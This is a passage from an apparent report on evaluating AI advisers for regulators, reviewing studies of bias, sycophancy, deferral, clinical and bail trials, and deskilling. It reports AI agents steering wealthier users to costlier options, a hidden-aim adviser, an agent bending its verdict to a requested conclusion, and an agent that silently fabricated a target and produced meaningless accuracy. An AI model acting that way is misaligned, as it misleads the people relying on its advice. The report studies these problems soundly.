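Experts had agreed in advance on the right answers to these cases, so an ordinary accuracy test could expose such an adviser, as long as it behaved the same way in testing as in use. A hidden aim is harder to find when it affects only judgement calls.

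An adviser can also lean toward certain options without anyone having planted the bias. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 experiments on 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users. Eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even when their requests were identical to those of other users. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option, and agents also inferred wealth from unrelated emails. Blocking financial details largely removed the gap, but blocking other details did not, and for insurance it sometimes widened the gap by up to 40%.

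The regulator can also use this method of changing one irrelevant fact and checking whether the advice changes. The most revealing fact to change would be the name of the company whose model was involved in the incident. If the adviser gives more lenient advice when the model comes from its own developer, the official needs to know that before asking it whether to withdraw a model.

### Advice bent towards the user

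A fixed bias pushes every user the same way, whereas sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, pushes each user further in the direction they already favour. Its most obvious form is open agreement, but The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about scholarly publishing, explains that an assistant may also adopt the user's perspective and play down inconvenient evidence.

The regulator can measure sycophancy by giving the adviser the same file many times and saying at random that the official favours A or B:

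sycophancy = share of advice for A when the official favours A − share for A when the official favours B.

This test needs no human participants, so the regulator could run it hundreds of times before buying the adviser and repeat it after every update.

In the immigration study, when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its numerical estimates hardly changed, and the rise came mostly from the agent leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. When the prompt only introduced an anti-immigration viewpoint, both agents in the study changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed the same.

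In this experiment, the adviser distorted its conclusion only in response to an explicit request, which is closer to obedience than to flattery. An official could make such a request by accident. "Find the evidence for withdrawing the model" sounds like an ordinary instruction, but it might produce a brief whose conclusion doesn't follow from its figures.

In the cooperative trial, coin flips decided whether the agent agreed with a view the analyst had already stated. Analysts kept their view in 94% of cases when it agreed and 40% when it disagreed. Suppose an official's first view is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and the official responds to the adviser as these analysts did. An adviser that disagreed in all 30 would lead the official to correct 18 of them, while one that always agreed would lead the official to correct only about 2. However, the analysts' choices had no wrong answers and there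 were only 38 cases, so the real difference could be much smaller.

Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. According to Tech Digest, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that about one in 1,300 showed signs of "reality distortion", meaning that the AI may have distorted the user's beliefs. That is a small share, but a service with millions of users would still have many such conversations. Users also tended to give favourable ratings to conversations in which the model overreached, so a developer that trains on user ratings may encourage the behaviour. None of these results measures how much worse professionals decide when an adviser flatters them.

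### Is it wrong to follow a good adviser?

If both options are defensible, an analyst who takes the agent's suggestion hasn't made a mistake. Someone who knows little about farming has good reason to accept a sensible proposal and save their effort for something else, as people do with competent colleagues.

Unaided human judgement isn't a neutral standard either. The 73 teams that studied immigration using identical data reached estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis linked their methods and conclusions to the researchers' prior views. If someone's prior view has to settle such a choice, the official's isn't obviously better than the adviser's.

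The human teams at least disagreed in public, so readers could see how much depended on judgement. If every office uses the same adviser, that disagreement can disappear, because copies of one model share errors. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where scientists already work with AI agents. A bias shared by those agents could affect the studies meant to detect it.

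Deferral also undermines accountability, because people normally take a signature on an order to mean that somebody considered the alternatives. An official who has never heard the case for the wider base rate cannot properly explain to the hospitals that lose a service why the regulator rejected that rate.

Deferring to the adviser seems harmless when either option would lead to the same decision. It becomes a fault when the choice could change the result and the official cannot say why a reasonable person might choose differently. A supervisor can check this in two minutes by asking the official for the best argument against the option in the draft.

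Deferral can also hide ordinary mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate. But it may help explain why expertise gave the cooperative's analysts so little protection, because knowing a field helps people recognise invalid work, and a defensible option contains no mistake to recognise.

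### Remedies

The Anthropic trial did not test any remedy for deferral. The evidence for the remedies usually suggested comes from experiments on other problems or from parts of the trial that had another purpose.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Give the best case for every option | For-and-against formats in ordinary decisions, with mixed results | Using them to reduce the effect of a lean |
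| Ask for the user's view first | Whether people with a stated view still switch, which 60% did | Requiring a view from everyone |
| Disclose the lean | How often an agent repeats its default choices | Whether people allow for a lean once they know about it |
| Add a differently built adviser | Whether two agents use different methods | Whether their disagreement improves people's decisions |

The easiest change is to have the adviser give both sides. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests adding this to the standing instructions that an agent reads before it starts work, so that the agent points out each choice and explains why a competent analyst might decide differently. The adviser could still lean toward one side through the order of its arguments or the care it takes over each, so the regulator should repeat the coin-flip test with the new instructions.

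Asking for the official's view before the adviser gives advice is useful even if the official later switches, because it leaves a record of what the adviser changed. But the official's view should be hidden from the adviser, which may otherwise repeat it, as in the trial with clinicians.

The regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer to disclose the adviser's lean, which the developer may not know about. It could run the adviser 20 times on the same judgement call and print the result beside the advice, for example "favoured the narrower count in 18 of 20 runs". Officials may still adjust too little for the lean, since people tend to underestimate how much an AI summary has influenced them.

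A second adviser can expose choices that the first made without saying so. In the immigration study, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. An official who saw both analyses would at least learn that there was a choice of method. Agreement between the advisers would prove less, since both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale.

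A more thorough approach is to have the agent run the analysis with every combination of choices. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 versions, well below the 53 that Claude Code averaged per run in the immigration study. If 15 of the 16 support restrictions, the adviser's lean hardly matters. If only 9 do, the official knows that the decision depends on judgement and can spend the remaining time on whichever choice changes the result most. An adviser listing the choices could leave out the decisive one, so the official should ask a colleague to add to the list before the agent starts.

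## Testing the tool on real decisions

The regulator could run every test described so far without learning whether its adviser leads to better decisions on live cases. Medicine has gone furthest in testing this. Researchers usually start with written cases that have known answers, move on to real patients' records, and end with randomised trials that track patients' outcomes.

Few AI decision-support tools are tested on real decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) cite a recent review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine. Among the studies that used real-world data, only 19 were randomised trials. The models beat the people they were compared with in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians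 more experienced.

### Written cases

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues scored doctors on their diagnostic reasoning in written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources.

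Bentegeac and colleagues found a much larger effect in kidney disease. Their 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, made 556 assessments of complex cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. This is augmentation without synergy, mainly because doctors relied too little on GPT-5. They corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 assessments where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Only one right answer became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion.

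The doctors with AI also gave an answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never got help. The doctors with AI may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Comparing their first and final answers gives a gain of 32 points, while the randomised comparison gives 20. A regulator could overstate its adviser's benefit in the same way if it compared officials' provisional estimates with their final ones.

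Two more trials help explain why results differ so much. In one by Everett and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues describe, doctors followed a set procedure for working with the AI. The other comes closer to a real appointment, because the doctors had to ask for the relevant facts, which a written case would have included. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses.

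| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Other help for doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above both groups | Conventional resources |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% and 85%, with two procedures | 90% | Conventional resources |
| Kidney cases, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | None |
| Simulated consultations, 2026 | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not reported | None |

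The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. Even so, the gains were largest where unaided doctors did worst and had nothing else to consult. Some of the benefit in those trials may have come from having any help at all. The regulator's officials already have search engines, colleagues and old case files, so a trial that took these away would make the adviser look more useful than it is.

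The way advice reaches people may matter too. Everyone with AI in the kidney trial saw a prepared suggestion, while doctors with a chatbot have to work out what to ask it. Training may also matter. In a trial in a lower-middle-income country, physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model's help, compared with 42.6% without it. No trial has varied all these features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

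The consultation trial also had a good way to measure overreliance. The assistant produced diagnoses even when the doctor could not see them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because some cases mislead both people and software. So only the 17-point difference suggests overreliance, and it might be due to chance (p = 0.09).

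These consultations were still easier than real ones in one respect, because GPT-4o played the patients and was also one of the models behind the assistant. A patient and an adviser built on the same model may describe symptoms in similar terms, which real patients have no reason to do.

### Records of real patients

Real past cases contain gaps and contradictions that are missing from cases written for a test. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

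The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the unaided one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of the unaided ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. In 6.5% of cases, however, the cardiologists who used AMIE reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant.

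One of AMIE's mistakes shows why real records make a better test. AMIE had no access to the dates of patients' scans. In one case it found two different measurements of how well the heart was pumping and concluded that one must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the scans. An adviser reading an incident file could make the same mistake with descriptions of a network from before and after a repair.

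The trial measured what specialists thought of the assessments, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better. The specialists seem to have preferred the AI-assisted answers partly because they were more comprehensive. That is an advantage if the extra content matters, but the specialists could also have favored answers just for being longer.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of a tool that clinicians in Kenya were already using with patients. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its record system that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. For the review, physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and compared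 the notes before and after the advice.

The advice was excellent by most measures, agreeing with local guidelines in 99% of cases and containing hallucinations in 3.4%. But it included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part.

The physicians had also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes. The tool helped reduce the risk in 118 encounters, or 8.0% of the total. According to the study's abstract, the risk was fully mitigated in all 118, but in the detailed results it was fully mitigated in 67 and partly in 51. In another 362, clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

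Clinicians took up 58% of the harmful recommendations, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the notes that had one. These two figures may not be comparable. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 harmful recommendations rated as major, they found that many were judgement calls and most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians can follow that kind of advice without changing anything, but they have to rewrite the plan to remove a risk. Some of the gap may therefore exist because it is easier to leave a note unchanged.

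The 118 reduced risks and 67 harmful recommendations don't establish that the tool was a net benefit, because the counts ignore how serious each one was and the study had no group without the tool. Clinicians also chose when to use the tool, so these patients may not have been typical. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice, but a review of under 1,500 records would probably miss a rare but severe harm.

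### A trial that followed patients

The same clinics then ran a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, still based on GPT-4o. The new version read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal according to how serious a problem it found. Officers could ignore the signal.

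The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the events.

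Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures suggest harm and the adjusted one suggests benefit, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and with only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily give one clinic mostly officers with the tool.

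An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mostly mild cases | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with more serious cases | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,500 (1.7%) | 96 of 4,500 (2.1%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, but it looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined because more of the patients seen with the tool attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan analysis accounted for it by allowing each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate, which also keeps one officer with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

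The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model. Each officer worked either with the tool or without it, so the data alone can't show whether a difference in results came from the tool or from the officers' skill. The tool had an estimated benefit at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

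### How small an effect a trial can see

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of n patients and a failure rate of p, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

The factor 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual standard of significance. With p = 0.02 and n = 4,700,

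2.8 × √(0.0392 / 4,700) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points. The tool would have to cut failures from 2% to about 1.2%.

Even that is optimistic, because it treats patients as independent. Patients who see the same officer are affected by that officer's habits, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different officer. The trial's designers expected this to raise the number of patients they needed by half. With that correction, the smallest detectable difference is about 1 percentage point, which matches the fall from 2% to 1% that the designers planned to detect. A tool that prevented a third of all treatment failures would have had only about an even chance of showing a significant benefit.

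The trial's estimate was a reduction of about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, or half a percentage point. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 18,000 patients in each group. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, affecting 17 patients in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in these events would take nearly 70,000 patients per group, even before correcting for patients who shared an officer. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

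The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe, but it could not have detected a small increase in deaths.

### Better notes, uncertain outcomes

The trial did find clear improvements in the officers' records. In the 2,000 encounters that physicians reviewed, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues argue that such improvements may eventually lead to better health.

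That may be true, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a better note doesn't always mean that the officer reasoned better or treated the patient differently. Correct use of antibiotics, for example, did not clearly change. Similarly, the regulator's adviser could make briefing papers more thorough within weeks, and people could be pleased with them, without the quality of decisions changing.

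Other explanations for the lack of a clear effect are more favorable to the tool. Penda Health already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less to improve. Officers who used the tool may have passed on what they learned to colleagues in the same clinic who didn't have it, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access. A stronger model might do better. The trial is good evidence that this tool had no dramatic effect in these clinics, but only weak evidence for any more specific conclusion.

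### When a decision hides its own outcome

Researchers can phone a Kenyan patient to find out whether treatment worked, whichever clinical officer the patient saw. But when an AI model is withdrawn, they can't observe what would have happened if it had stayed in use. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

American courts have the same problem. Soon after an arrest, a judge may release the person without payment or require cash bail. The judge's mistake is visible when someone who was released commits a new crime, but not when the judge demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

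Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A simple formula, much cruder than a modern language model, calculates the score from the arrested person's age and criminal history.

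Because chance decided who got a score, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. Call their number N per 1,000. Some of them the judge rightly releases, and the rest receive needless bail. With invented figures:

| Per 1,000 people | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 595 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 145 |
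| Needless bail | N − 600 | N − 595 |

Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when one column is subtracted from the other. With the score, the judge makes five fewer mistaken releases but imposes bail needlessly in five more cases, so the total number of mistakes is the same. The method can measure only the change in the number of mistakes, not how many judges make. It also assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so arrested people must not know whether the judge has seen a score.

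In the real data, which covered 1,891 first arrests, judges agreed with the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75% when they had. Seeing the score made no clear difference to mistakes of either kind.

The score is harder to evaluate on its own because no case was decided by it alone, so the researchers calculated a range for how well it would have performed. Among the 943 people whose judge had no score, the judge released 195 who would have been given bail under the score, and the researchers could see how those people behaved. The judge gave bail to another 89 who would have been released under the score, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. In the best case for the score, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, and in the worst case none would have. The range is narrow enough to be useful only if the judge and the score mostly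 agree.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that relying on the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. For new crimes, judges were clearly better only if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. For violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. The score alone was not clearly better under any weighting. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judges.

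These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases and come from a single county, so they don't show that algorithms are generally harsher than judges. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, where judges were harsher than the algorithm. Utah judges who had not seen the score demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 9.4% in Wisconsin. Each place has its own rules for turning scores into recommendations, and the Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing. A tool's record in one institution may be a poor guide to how it will do in another. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes from the wider research on courts that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

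The Utah paper also questions what counts as a good decision. Under the Wisconsin method, bail counts as correct if the person would have committed a crime when released, even if bail did nothing to prevent it. Imai and colleagues sort people into four groups: those who would commit no new crime either way, those whom bail would stop, those whom bail would push into crime, and those who would commit one regardless. Bail helps only with those it would stop, but a score that predicts behaviour after release doesn't distinguish them from those who would commit a crime regardless, so the official needs a separate forecast for each option.

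Scoring decisions on this basis requires the stronger assumption that researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome. This assumption is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the same documents the judges saw. It would be much less plausible in a ministry, where an official may have changed their mind after a phone call that nobody wrote down.

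### A checklist for a government trial

The regulator faces all these difficulties together. Suppose it receives 200 incident reports a year and gives officials the adviser for a random 100 of them. If 5% of incidents normally lead to another, it can expect five repeats among the 100 handled without the adviser. Even if the adviser prevented every repeat in the other group, the difference between five and zero would not be statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.06). If ten regulators ran the trial together for three years, they would have 6,000 reports and could detect a fall from 5% to about 3.4%. The smallest detectable fall would be somewhat larger once they allowed for officials who each handle many cases.

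A trial of decision support in government should therefore start with these steps:

1. **Fix the main outcome and the smallest worthwhile improvement.** Put both into the power formula before the trial begins. If there are too few cases, find partners, or state in advance that the trial cannot settle the question of rare harms.
2. **Randomise within each office.** Every office should have cases both with and without the adviser, so that an office with difficult cases can't distort the total. Assigning cases at random needs fewer of them than assigning officials, but officials may carry lessons from one case to the next.
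3. **Let the comparison group keep its usual help.** Officials without the adviser should still have their search tools, files and colleagues.
4. **Run the adviser silently on the comparison cases.** Its stored answers will show how it would have done alone, and how often officials make the same mistakes without seeing its advice.
5. **Pick an early outcome that is close to the harm.** Repeat incidents within six months or orders overturned on appeal are better than the quality of briefing papers. If reviewers must judge the decisions themselves, hide which ones involved the adviser.
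6. **List which outcomes each choice will hide.** Plan the comparison around those gaps before collecting any data.
7. **Give outsiders the power to stop the trial.** In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A regulator should agree beforehand on which events would trigger such a review.
8. **Record every change to the adviser.** If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the result will describe a mixture of two tools.
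9. **Keep following the cases after the trial ends.** Fourteen days was too short to reveal slow effects in the clinics, such as a loss of clinical skill, and a developer's response to a withdrawal order may take years to become clear.

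## Supervising the tool in service: skill, records and responsibility

An AI tool that passed its trial can stop helping a year later, even if the software works as before. Officials who once opened its sources may stop doing so, or may tire of its warnings and ignore them. They may also get worse at judging a report without it. If the supplier replaces the model, the trial result applies to a version that is no longer in use.

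### What a single session misses

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a longer trial could separate. In an invented example, a group of regulators measures how often officials are right in the twelfth month of a trial:

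| Officials' history | Right in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the adviser | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in month 12 | 82% |
| Had it all year | 76% |
| Had it until month 12, then lost it | 65% |

The immediate effect is the gain for first-time users over people who never had the adviser, here 12 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here −6 points. Together they give the global effect of 6 points, which is the regulators' gain from the adviser after a year. A one-session experiment would have found only the 12 points. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the adviser with people who never had it. Here it is −5 points, and nobody would notice this loss while the adviser was working.

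Most trials can't separate these effects. If researchers give some people the tool throughout and others never, they can track the global effect from month to month, but they can't tell how much of it comes from habituation or how people would do if they lost the tool. If they instead show each person advice on a random selection of their cases, as the checklist for a government trial allows, they may get even the global effect wrong.

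If an adviser is right 80% of the time and officials gradually come to accept 20 more of every 100 pieces of advice, right and wrong alike, the earlier formula for indiscriminate acceptance gives an accuracy gain of 0.2 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 12 percentage points. Officials in a trial who see advice on only half of their cases get half the exposure, so in Wang and Baiocchi's model they would accept only 10 more of every 100, which adds 6 points. The trial would therefore understate the benefit of full use by 6 points. If officials grew tired of the advice instead, the trial would overstate the benefit.

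Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. In any month, researchers can estimate all four effects by comparing new starters, long-term users, people who have just stopped and people who never started.

The drawback is that this design needs many decision-makers. In simulations where people slowly became more deferential, it needed more than about 175 to estimate the global effect better than randomising cases did if past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 if the influence was weak. With ten officials, the regulator could put only one person on each schedule of a five-period trial and would learn almost nothing from it. The design also assumes that the tool never changes, that it gives a single recommendation and that colleagues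 don't influence one another. None of these assumptions holds for a language model in a busy office. For a small regulator, the paper's definition of skill loss is more useful than its trial design.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others.

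The researchers compared only examinations without AI. The 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, and their total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which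 can strongly affect how much they find.

Chance may have contributed too. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The effect was about as large after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

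When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or these patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that trials may exaggerate the tool's benefit if doctors in the comparison group use it on other days. Comparing 25.3% with the 22.4% found without AI, for example, would make the AI look useful, although both rates are lower than before it was introduced.

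A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

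| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's final rate clearly differed from its first. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, so the trial doesn't rule out deskilling.

Both results may also be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear once the AI is gone. That would do little to reassure the regulator, because in a sudden outage its staff, like the Polish doctors, would have to work without help they were used to having.

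Longer-term evidence is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a "reassuring signal", though doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians that found only the Polish study. Skill loss from AI advice is therefore plausible but unproven.

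### People who never learn the skill

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers using an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had finished the programming task only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

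The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work. Anthropic suggests that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the researchers formed them afterwards, so keener learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

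The hiring-test study described earlier, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, shows what people can miss when they finish work with an AI agent without understanding it. Only five of its 20 participants were data scientists. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. When told only to do the task, the agent made up a substitute for the missing records from certain facts about employees, then "predicted" it from the same facts. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

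Afterwards, the researchers asked the 18 people who reached this stage to explain what they had made. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, while the other eleven had completed 76%. Two designers completed everything but could answer none of the questions about it. Experts understood more on average, but three of the eight scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review it. People who trusted the agent more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

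The study covered a single two-hour session, so it didn't measure whether skills fade over months. But it suggests that a regulator that judges staff by how many briefs they finish will reward those who understand their briefs least.

The design of the tool may help people keep their skills. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people using an AI assistant received feedback on how they were using it, to help them judge when to do the thinking themselves. On a later test without AI, they scored close to people who had never had the assistant.

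### When an office can let a skill go

In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and say reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or misleading.

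This argument is strong if a tool is always available and always better, because making people practise a worse method would then take time and prevent nothing. A rough calculation with invented figures shows which of the two conditions matters more to the regulator.

Its officials handle 200 reports a year, and the adviser is unavailable for 1% of them. If officials' unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, they make 0.2 more errors a year on the two reports they handle alone. The adviser is also wrong on 5% of reports, or about ten a year. If officials lose skill and catch 20% of those errors instead of 40%, they miss two more a year. In this example, the loss of skill adds ten times as many errors when officials check the adviser as when they work without it.

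An office can therefore drop a skill more safely if nobody needs it to judge the tool's output. Officials could forget how to format a citation, but they would still need to be able to tell whether a log entry supports the developer's account. The calculation assumes that outages happen at random. A cyberattack that caused a serious incident might also disable the adviser, which would make the unaided skill much more valuable.

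An office that waits to see whether it misses a skill may find the skill hard to recover. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model, not a study of real users, in which lost skill makes giving up AI harder the longer people have used it. New staff have to learn the skill before they can maintain it. An early-career biologist interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. A regulator could similarly have new officials handle their first cases without the AI adviser.

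### Two offices with a 99% acceptance rate

Once the adviser is in service, the figure a manager sees most easily is how often officials accept its advice. Two invented offices each accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Office with an excellent tool | Office with an absent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 992 | 900 |
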